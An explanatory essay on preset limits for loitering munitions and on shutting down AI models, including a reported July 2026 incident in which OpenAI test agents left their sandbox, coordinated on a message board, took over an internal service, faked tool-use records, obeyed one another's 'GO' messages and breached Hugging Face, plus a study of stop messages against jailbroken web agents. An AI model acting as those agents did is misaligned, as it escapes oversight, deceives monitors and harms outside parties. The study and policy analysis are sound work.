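Russia's V2U loitering munition first appeared in combat in February 2025. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), it can use AI to navigate and to strike. That account comes from Ukraine's military intelligence, which has access to battlefield evidence but is a party to the war.

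This doesn't prove that weapons now routinely find and attack targets with no human involved. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no such system on the Ukrainian battlefield, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. "AI targeting" may mean only pixel-locking. But according to Janes' reference work on drones, the Hornet can autonomously detect, track and engage targets, so the think tank's finding may already be out of date.

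A Ukrainian drone maker says that in a test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, around 2024, it sent ten quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they met, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes that Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and Ukraine disputes the account. If the maker is telling the truth, this is much better evidence than the paragraph about Libya, because it comes from people who say they ran the test.

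OECD's *Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions* (2026) describes a partnership to make the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy for the US military. Palladyne AI's *HARPY* advertises missions of up to nine hours and full autonomy. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), current American concepts require a person to make the final decision to engage. The Harop easily meets this requirement, but the Harpy meets it only if launching the weapon counts as the final decision.

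### The case for long unsupervised flights

The Harpy's designers had good reason to let it wait, because the radars that guide surface-to-air missiles can move and switch off. Such missiles brought down more than 200 American aircraft in Vietnam. An air force may know that a radar is somewhere in a valley without knowing where, and the radar may transmit only briefly. A weapon that circles for hours can strike when the signal appears. It also protects aircraft when no signal appears, because a radar crew that keeps its set off to stay alive can't shoot at them.

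The military argument against requiring approval is that the approval may never arrive. Air defences worth attacking tend to be in areas where the enemy is jamming communications. As Brookings points out, a rule that a soldier must approve each target would undermine these weapons where they are most useful.

This argument justifies less than it seems to. A military radar emits a signal that few civilian objects imitate, and it may stand well away from houses, but neither is true of a truck. The Harop also shows that a weapon can be supervised for at least part of a nine-hour flight. An army that has a working link for most of the flight loses little by using it, and the argument from jamming applies only while the link is down. Even for radars the argument is incomplete, because a matching signal shows that a radar is there but not who is standing next to it.

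The humanitarian objection is that nobody can properly judge an attack whose time, place and victims are still unknown. Bode and Watts argue that long flights over wide areas separate the operator's judgment from the moment of violence, and that a machine firing whenever its sensors find a match removes any chance of mercy. They worry most about weapons that can attack people in towns, where the scene is complicated and changes quickly.

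Defenders of loitering munitions reply that the alternatives are worse. Nobody can call back a mortar shell or an unguided rocket, whereas an operator with a camera can watch a house for 20 minutes, see a child come out, and call off the attack. This is a strong reply if the choice is between a supervised munition and a mortar, and banning the munition could then lead to more civilian deaths.

An unsupervised munition can't be recalled after launch, and neither can a shell. But a shell may land a minute after it is fired, while the munition may strike hours after launch, which leaves more time for the attack to become a mistake. At the middle rate in the earlier illustration, the chance of a change that would be reason to cancel the attack is less than 0.1% in one minute, compared with 36% in nine hours.

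## Limits set before launch

Even if nobody can contact a weapon after launch, its owner can limit beforehand how long it searches, over what area, for which types of target, and how many times it attacks. Once a limit runs out, the weapon makes itself harmless without waiting for a message, which is called self-neutralisation. A jammer can't block such a limit, but the limit won't protect a school bus that stops beside a targeted truck within the permitted area and time.

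Mines posed the same problem long before drones did. A mine may stay armed for months before a target sets it off. Its owner will never see that target and usually cannot switch the mine off remotely.

### Sea mines and the one-hour rule

*Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) forbids laying unanchored mines that explode when a ship touches them, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored ones must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed.

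The one-hour rule is a timed lease that nobody can renew. A cable keeps an anchored mine within a set area, and the mine disarms if the cable snaps. A taut cable would be much harder for an enemy to fake than a satellite signal.

The convention had large gaps. Countries whose mines could not yet disarm themselves only had to convert them as soon as possible, and the rules applied only if every country fighting in the war had joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, finds that the rules have not strictly applied in any war since, though it also concludes that they influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that generally bind countries whether or not they have signed a treaty. The convention also doesn't cover most modern sea mines, which respond to a ship's magnetism, noise or pressure instead of its touch.

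### Land mines: 10% and one in 1,000

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on land mines, sets maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of landing. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it when a vital part, such as a battery, permanently runs out, so that at most one in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days.

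If q is the chance that the backup fails in a mine that has not self-destructed, and 10% of mines have not, the treaty requires

0.10 × q ≤ 0.001, so q ≤ 0.01

Of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 do fail, the backup may fail in at most 1% of them. A maker whose mines fail to self-destruct only 2% of the time could use a backup that fails 5% of the time.

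The backup may fail in at most 1% of the mines whose first mechanism has already failed, but whatever broke the first mechanism may have broken the backup too. If a hard landing ruins both mechanisms in 0.5% of the mines but leaves those mines able to explode, at least 50 of the 10,000 still work after 120 days, five times the limit of 10. A battery is a good backup for a timer because the two have little in common. A mine that needs electricity to explode stops working when its battery is flat, even if the timer has failed.

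Makers can test whether mines meet these figures, because the roughly 3,000 trials needed are feasible for mines, though not for a rocket's destruct system. But the treaty's standard covers only design and construction, and mines in mud or frost may do worse. Even a mine that no longer works contains explosive, and a farmer who finds a mine can't tell whether it still works.

The treaty is strictest about mines that nobody monitors. Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand need no self-destruct mechanism if they are inside a marked, fenced area that military personnel monitor. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and the treaty sets no limits on their failure rates.

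Major military powers accepted these rules, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine, according to Verdragenbank's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, a Dutch government record. China postponed applying the self-destruction rules to its existing mines, as the treaty allowed until December 2007.

The treaty does not cover loitering munitions, because it defines a mine as a munition on or near the ground. A drone that lands beside a road and attacks when its own sensors detect a truck would nearly fit that definition.

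### Time and area

A time limit is the easiest to enforce. A timer starts at launch and disarms the warhead when it reaches zero. Like a refinery's safety system, the timer should have its own power and circuit. A quartz clock that is off by 20 parts in a million gains or loses less than a second in nine hours, so the weapon doesn't need to get the time from satellites, whose signals an enemy could forge to make the limit expire early or never.

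An area limit can rule out most of the ground a weapon could reach. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering munitions*, report that anti-personnel types have a range of 5 to 50 kilometres and can fly for 15 minutes to six hours. A weapon with a 50-kilometre range could reach about 7,850 square kilometres, and limiting it to a box two kilometres on a side would reduce that to four.

The weapon stays in the box by comparing its position with a stored boundary, so a defender can interfere by sending false position signals. Satellite navigation relies on faint radio signals from space, which a stronger transmitter nearby can imitate. If false signals place the weapon three kilometres west of its true position, it flies three kilometres east to correct the error. It could then search a town three kilometres east of the box while its computer shows it inside the box. A defender would probably rather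 send it towards the attacker's own troops, but may not care what lies on the way. False signals can also make the weapon stop while it is still inside the box, by making it calculate that it has left.

The weapon can check its position against motion sensors, which need no outside signal but become less accurate over time. If their error grows by one kilometre an hour, a sudden three-kilometre jump in the satellite position is obviously false. But an enemy could shift the satellite position by one kilometre an hour and stay within the sensors' error, and the weapon would reach the town in three hours. With a time limit of 20 minutes, it could go only about 330 metres off course.

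An owner who expects errors of up to 300 metres should draw the boundary 300 metres inside the permitted area on every side. In this example, that leaves a box 1.4 kilometres wide, with less than half the original area.

The designer also has to decide what the weapon does when it can't establish its position. If it disarms, anyone who can jam satellite navigation may be able to defend against it, but if it carries on, it may drift far outside its area, as the Snark did.

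### Target types and number of attacks

A weapon enforces a limit on target types by comparing what its sensors detect with a stored description. Suppose its software recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. In a district with four tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it would on average match 3.6 tanks and two civilian vehicles. If it attacked one match at random, it would hit a civilian vehicle about 36% of the time. In a smaller area with the same four tanks but only 100 civilian vehicles, the figure would be about 3%. Whether the software is acceptable therefore depends partly on where the weapon is used.

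An enemy can hide a tank so that it no longer fits a weapon's target description, or set up a decoy that does. The enemy could also place a radar transmitter on a hospital to draw in a weapon like the Harpy, or to deter its owner from launching it. When both armies use the same model of tank, a description of the tank doesn't show which side it belongs to.

A loitering munition can attack only once, so limits on the number of attacks matter more for drones that carry several bombs and for groups of drones. A single drone can keep its own count, as long as the count survives a restart. A group of 20 drones that may make five attacks between them has to share its count by radio. If jamming splits the group in two, each half might make all five attacks. The owner can avoid this by arming only five of the drones, but then loses attacks if the enemy shoots those drones down.

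Decoys can also use up a weapon's permitted attacks. If one real tank is placed among four convincing dummies, a weapon permitted one attack has a one in five chance of selecting the real tank.

If the weapon can receive messages, an enemy may try to forge new limits. A sensible precaution is to have the weapon accept only messages that shorten its time limit or shrink its permitted area. A forger could then stop the weapon early but could not send it outside its original area. The owner loses some flexibility, since a crew that finds a target just outside that area must launch another weapon.

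### What a shorter limit costs

A short time limit makes a weapon less likely to attack after circumstances have changed, but more weapons run out of time before finding a target. The following figures are invented. They assume that a target appears on average once every two hours and that the weapon attacks it at once. As in the earlier illustration, a change that should cancel the attack happens on average once every 20 hours. The last column assumes that weapons that find no target try to self-destruct and that 10% fail, as the mines treaty allows.

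| Time limit | Attacks while the decision still holds | Attacks after it should have been cancelled | Finds nothing | Unexploded weapons per 1,000 launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 38% | 0.9% | 61% | 61 |
| 2 hours | 61% | 2.6% | 37% | 37 |
| 4 hours | 81% | 5.6% | 14% | 14 |
| 9 hours | 90% | 8.6% | 1% | 1 |

Cutting the limit from nine hours to one prevents about nine-tenths of the wrongful attacks, but it wastes most of the weapons and leaves far more unexploded. A battery backup as good as the treaty requires would eventually leave fewer than one in 1,000 able to work, though the explosive would remain. If the weapons neutralised themselves instead of exploding, all 610 unused ones in the first row would leave explosive on the ground.

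To find the best limit, let V be the value of a justified attack, D the harm done by one that should have been cancelled, and c the rate of cancelling changes. An attack after t hours does more good than harm on average if

V × e^(−ct) > D × (1 − e^(−ct))

The two sides are equal at

T = ln(1 + V/D) / c

If a wrongful attack does ten times as much harm as a justified one does good, the best time limit is about 1.9 hours when there is one change every 20 hours. The limit drops to 11 minutes in a busy town with a change every two hours. At an isolated radar site with a change every 200 hours, it rises to 19 hours, which is longer than a Harpy can fly.

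This limit doesn't depend on how often targets appear. A commander may want to allow more time when targets are scarce, but that doesn't make a late attack any safer. The formula leaves out the cost of wasted weapons, which would justify waiting somewhat longer. It also requires a number for harm to civilians, and people will disagree about that number.

An enemy radar crew can wait out a Harpy by switching off its radar until the weapon reaches its time limit. To keep the radar off for 24 hours, an attacker needs three weapons with nine-hour limits, used one after another, or 12 with two-hour limits.

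An owner can make the enemy wait longer by setting each weapon's limit at random, say between one and three hours, and keeping it secret. The enemy then has to wait three hours to be sure, although the weapons last only two on average. The owner's troops also have to stay away for three hours unless somebody tells them the actual limit. With mines, the ones that outlast their limit also discourage an army from crossing as soon as it passes. An army that waits 30 days to cross a field of 1,000 scattered mines may still face up to 100.

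### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It also requires those planning an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods.

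The article doesn't specify to whom the change must become apparent, which matters when nobody can see the target or reach the weapon. On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel applies only to people who learn of a reason to cancel and can still act on it. A gunner doesn't break the law merely because a fired shell can't turn back, and the same would apply to someone who launched a loitering munition that is now out of contact. The experts' working draft at the UN talks gives this reading some support, since it describes the law of war as binding states and individuals, not machines.

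The objection to this reading is that it would reward an army for not looking. If the army removed the camera from a weapon, no reason to cancel the attack could become apparent, so it would have no duty to cancel. On a broader reading, the army must consider at launch that it will be unable to cancel. Choosing a long unsupervised flight might then break the duty to take feasible precautions if the army could have used a supervised weapon or a shorter limit.

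The broader reading seems better, because a commander can foresee before launch that a precaution will be impossible afterwards. *Amended Protocol II* takes a similar approach to mines, listing the availability of alternatives among the circumstances that determine which precautions are feasible. When Israel joined that treaty, it declared that commanders must be judged on the information they had at the time. That is fair, but a commander who launches a nine-hour weapon over a town already knows that the information will soon be out of date.

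The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains Article 57, although customary law contains a similar duty. According to a United Nations transcript of the September 2026 talks, Turkey stated that it was not a party to the protocol and said that human control need not be constant and direct in every phase of a weapon's use.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

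The 2023 text of the directive requires testing to show that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that can't do this must end the attack or get further input from an operator. When the link is down, it can only end the attack. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a nine-hour search over a whole valley can comply.

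The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch a system's functions on and off, but these do not guarantee that a shutdown order will reach a weapon in flight. It also requires safeguards against tampering and cyberattack, and realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. False position signals are an obvious countermeasure to include in those tests. The 2012 version also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from choosing new targets by itself if it lost its communications link.

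The directive's main requirement is that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British parliament, calls this standard ambiguous and possibly elastic, which is a fair criticism of the phrase. The rules on time, area and testing are more useful because a weapon can fail to meet them, though only if its commander has set precise limits.

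### The UN talks after November 2026

Countries have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes *Amended Protocol II*. The convention has 128 member states, and any one of them can block a decision.

In 2023 the convention's expert group had already agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's working draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), added the number of attacks to these limits. Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. A weapon out of radio contact could meet this requirement with only a timer. That is sensible where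 jamming makes recall impossible, but it would also let an army leave out recall where recall would work.

Unlike the mines treaty, the draft has no numbers, so its limit on duration could be nine minutes or nine hours. The draft also bars a weapon from significantly changing its mission "without human intervention", but this wording would not exclude an enemy's forged instructions, which are also a form of human intervention.

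In the last week of negotiations, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep two provisions of a late draft, one allowing only humans to change a weapon's targets and mission, and one requiring a way to deactivate or neutralise it. The experts' final report, adopted early on 5 September, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which lost its references to predictability and reliability. Those references mattered because limits set in advance work only if the weapon reliably stays within them.

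The chair explained shortly before the adoption that the report classifies weapons by what they can do, not by what their makers designed them to do. On that reading, a Mini Harpy with an autonomous mode would seem to count as an autonomous weapon even if its crew says an operator always chooses the target. A weapon sent against a particular formation its crew has identified would be treated differently from one sent to find any tank in an area.

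The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The expert group will recommend whether the result should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, says a binding treaty is still possible.

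About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Before the conference, Austria, Brazil and five other countries had proposed opening treaty negotiations. Austria argued in September that another mandate to hold discussions would settle nothing, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

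At the same meeting, Russia said that existing law was sufficient and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. China and Britain supported further work by consensus. The United States prefers national guidelines, Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. It had earlier argued that "human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of existing law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

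The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Under this ban, an autonomous weapon that directly targets people would be unlawful even with a time limit. Russia argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. That may be true of some weapons, but it is no reason to reject limits on how long and where they operate, because an army could still use the more accurate weapon within those limits.

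Supporters of a treaty could take it to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In October, 163 states backed a call there to negotiate one. But a treaty binds only the countries that join, and those opposed to binding rules include the countries that make the Harpy, the Switchblade and the V2U.

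## Shutting down AI models in data centres

An AI model is easier to reach than a loitering munition because it runs on computers in fixed locations. But the same model may run in dozens of buildings at once, and anyone with a copy can start it somewhere else. A copy is a file of weights, the numbers that training produces and that software uses to answer each request.

### What can be switched off

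Shutdowns range from cutting off one customer's account to cutting the power to a whole site. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that each level of shutdown has one or more owners with the technical means to carry it out, and the owner is not always the model's developer. For example, if a developer rents its chips from a cloud company, only the cloud company can unplug them.

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, counted from the moment the owner decides to act.

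| What goes off | Usual owner | Speed | Side effects | Weaknesses and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account or session | Model provider | Seconds to minutes | One customer loses service | The culprit opens another account, or an intruder locks out honest customers |
| An agent's tools and credentials | The agent's user, or the services it logs in to | Seconds to minutes | Other programs that share the credentials stop too | The agent has credentials nobody knows about, or an attacker cancels a firm's logins |
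| A model service | Model provider and its cloud hosts | Minutes to hours | Every customer loses the model | A forgotten copy keeps running, or one forged order stops everybody's work |
| Network links | Data-centre operator or telecoms company | Seconds to minutes | Other traffic stops, perhaps including the operator's own monitoring | The agent finds another route, or an attacker cuts off a working service |
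| Chips | Data-centre operator | Seconds to minutes | Unsaved work disappears | Software restarts the job on other chips, or an intruder shuts down other customers' machines |
| A whole site | Data-centre operator | Minutes to hours | Everything in the building stops | Copies at other sites keep running, or a saboteur cuts the power |

Companies already sell switches for the first two levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The vendor says the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it", but that can only be true of credentials the product has on record.

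Unplugging chips or cutting the power may not stop a model. Operators expect chips to fail, so data centre software often moves a job from a dead chip to a working one. An operator who unplugs chips without first cancelling the job may only move the model to another rack. Data centres also have batteries and generators for power cuts, so cutting the outside supply may not stop the model for hours.

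Different incidents call for intervention at different levels. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an internet address or restricting access to the model may be enough against a malicious customer. An agent that has escaped without its operator knowing may require several broader stops and more coordination. Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident comes from, which effective stop is least disruptive, who controls it, how to contact them and how to verify the result.

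Trying the least disruptive stop first is not always best, because it may fail while the damage continues. Suppose that closing an account costs almost nothing and works with probability p, that it takes t minutes to find out whether it worked, and that shutting the whole service costs S. If the incident does h dollars of damage a minute, trying the account first is cheaper on average when

(1 − p) × (h × t + S) < S

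If p is 0.7, t is 10 minutes and S is 2 million dollars, it pays to start with the account as long as the damage is below about 467,000 dollars a minute. Above that, the operator should shut down the service at once.

Sometimes a model's owner can't cut off only the users a shutdown is meant for. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

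### Released weights

A company that keeps its model's weights private can stop the model by shutting down the servers that run it, whether they belong to the company or a hosting provider. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, even without an internet connection. Those copies can't be shut down remotely. The company could include software that checks for a stop order, but the person running the copy could delete the check. A website can remove the download and a court can ban the model's use, but neither stops someone who already has a copy and ignores the ban.

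The same is true of stolen weights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) considers two technical remedies: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. It rates both as low in readiness, meaning that not even working prototypes exist. Controlling who gets access in the first place is ready now. As with a munition out of radio contact, the useful precautions are those taken before release.

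Released weights protect against false stops. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it even if a regulator makes a mistake or a thief breaks into the developer's systems. This is an advantage, but it cannot be limited to hospitals, because others can also run their own copies.

### Licences for chips

Even a stolen model needs chips to run on, so some researchers have proposed building the off switch into the chips. Axios reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips work only with valid authorisation. The technology news site Slashdot describes a proposal in which a regulator would periodically renew a signed certificate on each chip. A chip with an expired certificate would stop or slow down. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* adds that a chip might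 also disable itself if someone tampered with it.

Such a licence is a timed lease. A shorter lease lets a regulator stop a model sooner, but makes a server outage more disruptive. Suppose a million chips have 30-day licences, with expiry dates spread evenly, and each renews on its last day. If the licensing server fails for one day, about 33,000 chips stop. But a regulator who tries to stop a dangerous model by refusing renewals may wait up to 30 days. With one-hour licences, the refusal takes effect within an hour, but anyone who can knock out the server for an hour can stop all million chips.

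Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could also keep renewing licences that the regulator wanted to expire. Today an attacker who wanted to stop most AI computing would have to break into many companies. Under a single licensing scheme, breaking into one server and stealing one key might be enough, and the victims would include every bank or hospital whose software ran on the licensed chips. According to Slashdot, the proposal warned that a badly implemented switch could become a target for criminals.

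Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of controls built into chips as low, but see no technological obstacle to controls at the data centre, including switches for its chips. Data-centre controls give each site its own switch, which limits what a single break-in can do. They are the better choice for now, although they won't help against a secret data centre.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what they could do. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

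This timeline combines OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with the longer account in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal service that supplies software. A message board grows from it |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
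| 27 June | A security alarm leads staff to the test. The on-call responders advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the service. Staff find that agents have taken control of it, take it offline and cancel their credentials |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. Agents get back onto the internet and rebuild their message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
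| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | Another alarm sounds at OpenAI, which starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test entirely |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

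Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, largely with its own AI, according to Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it learned that OpenAI's models were responsible.

The main failure was in how people decided to respond. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI had an alarm, knew which test had caused it and could have stopped the run, but the responders judged that unnecessary. On 5 July staff did act, but they repaired the service and let the tests start again. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

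Finding every copy also took time. Staff reported on 23 July that all work involving the research model's family had stopped, but on 29 July they found another, little-used version and shut it down. Stopping one model did not remove the keys that earlier agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found these keys and used them to regain control of the software service.

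Closing one agent's session would have made little difference to the attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI reviewing the incident, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

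The agents were looking for answers to the test. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI now wants to train its models to recognise an impossible task and stop. That would be useful, but it would depend on the model's cooperation.

### OpenAI's automatic shutdown

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered this test. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. The outside reviewers found that agents had successfully faked records of their tool use, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they checked,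 according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Monitors that rely on such records could miss what an agent actually did.

OpenAI says the new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

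An hour may be too long to wait for people to decide. On 11 July, agents obtained their first confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 and had shared working credentials on the message board by 05:04, only 26 minutes later. The rule works if the monitor catches the preparations a day ahead, but people will decide too late if the first warning is the break-in.

OpenAI therefore plans to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, and eventually to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe cases. It is also building a tool to halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or test. It told two members of Congress in a letter that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. One of the members, Greg Casar, criticised the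 company for not including a log of the hack.

An automatic stop suits internal tests because a false one wastes little more than computing time, but it suits customers' work less well. For long-running sessions, OpenAI has built a monitor that pauses the model and lets the user resume if the alarm was false. This keeps false stops short, but the user deciding whether to resume probably wants the job finished.

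Attackers also have a reason to steal a tool that can halt tests across a whole company. OpenAI's report warns that models may attack the controls, so the tool should run on machines that the agents under test can't reach.

### Stop messages that anyone can post

The agents in July sometimes obeyed stop and go messages from one another, although the senders had no authority to give orders. When one agent asked the others to hold while it prepared its next move, they waited. Another agent paused because it doubted it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

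If agents obey messages they happen to read, an outsider might be able to stop them with one. Lee and colleagues built a set of tests called KILLBENCH to check this. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal data or scanning a site for weaknesses, to carry out on seven websites built for the tests. Each request used one of ten known tricks for getting past a model's refusals. They put a stop message on the second page that the agent visited, so every agent that had not already refused would see it.

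The researchers used Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and a Qwen variant that somebody had stripped of its refusals and published on Hugging Face. They tried four kinds of message:

- a direct command to stop
- a warning that cites computer-crime laws
- a string of characters that a program had optimised to make models refuse
- a text that another program had refined by trial and error, to make the agent conclude that its task was illegitimate

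They also ran 250 harmless tasks on GPT-5.2 with the same messages in place.

| Message | Malicious agents that halted on seeing it | Harmless tasks that GPT-5.2 completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |
| Refined text | 47.1% | 22.0% |

The first column of figures averages over all the models and set-ups, which differed widely. The refined text stopped 98% of Grok-4.3 agents that could see images of the page. Averaged over all four messages, GPT-5.2 halted 46% of the time and Gemma4 9%. The Qwen model with its refusals removed still halted for the refined text 39% of the time, but almost never halted for the legal warning.

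An owner who expects such messages, such as a criminal, can make them much less effective simply by adding instructions to the agent. When the agent had standing instructions to ignore stop signals on web pages, the refined text worked in only 16% of cases and the direct command in 8%.

The refined text also disrupts a large share of harmless agents. Suppose 1,000 agents running GPT-5.2 visit a site and ten of them are malicious. Based on the researchers' figures for that model, the text would stop about five of the malicious agents and cause around 560 harmless tasks to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Lee and colleagues suggest that the site's owner could limit the damage by placing the text only where an agent could do serious harm, such as on payment pages.

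These numbers come from a single run of each test, and the harmless tasks used only one model. They also measure whether an agent halted, not whether it did harm. An agent might never visit the page with the message, so the rate of successful stops would probably be lower in practice.

The messages have no authentication, so people other than the site's owner could use them. A vandal could put one in a product review, or a shop could try to stop agents that compare its prices with a rival's. Criminals already hide instructions in web pages to redirect agents, and developers are trying to make models ignore such instructions. Since the July incident, for example, OpenAI has been training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. If this training works, it will also make stop messages less effective.

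Developers are right to do this, because an agent that obeys strangers is more dangerous than one that ignores an unauthenticated request to stop. Lee and colleagues see the messages as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for telling agents what they may do. Such a channel would help with agents whose owners follow the rules, but a malicious owner could ignore it, and somebody would have to stop that agent at one of the levels in the first table.

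### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on AI shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies with at least 500 million dollars a year in revenue from AI systems that each took more than 100 million dollars' worth of computing to develop. A company would have to be able to:

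- stop running a model
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the model down altogether

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider a graduated approach that starts with slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities and can move users to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

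The department could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least 100 million dollars of economic damage
- an AI system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
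- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last of these is very broad. Read literally, it could cover an agent that misunderstands its task and books the wrong flight, although the department's response would have to be proportionate. The power is narrow in another way, because it applies only after an incident has happened. It would not cover a model that is merely capable of serious hacking, which was the concern in June when the government used export law against Anthropic's models.

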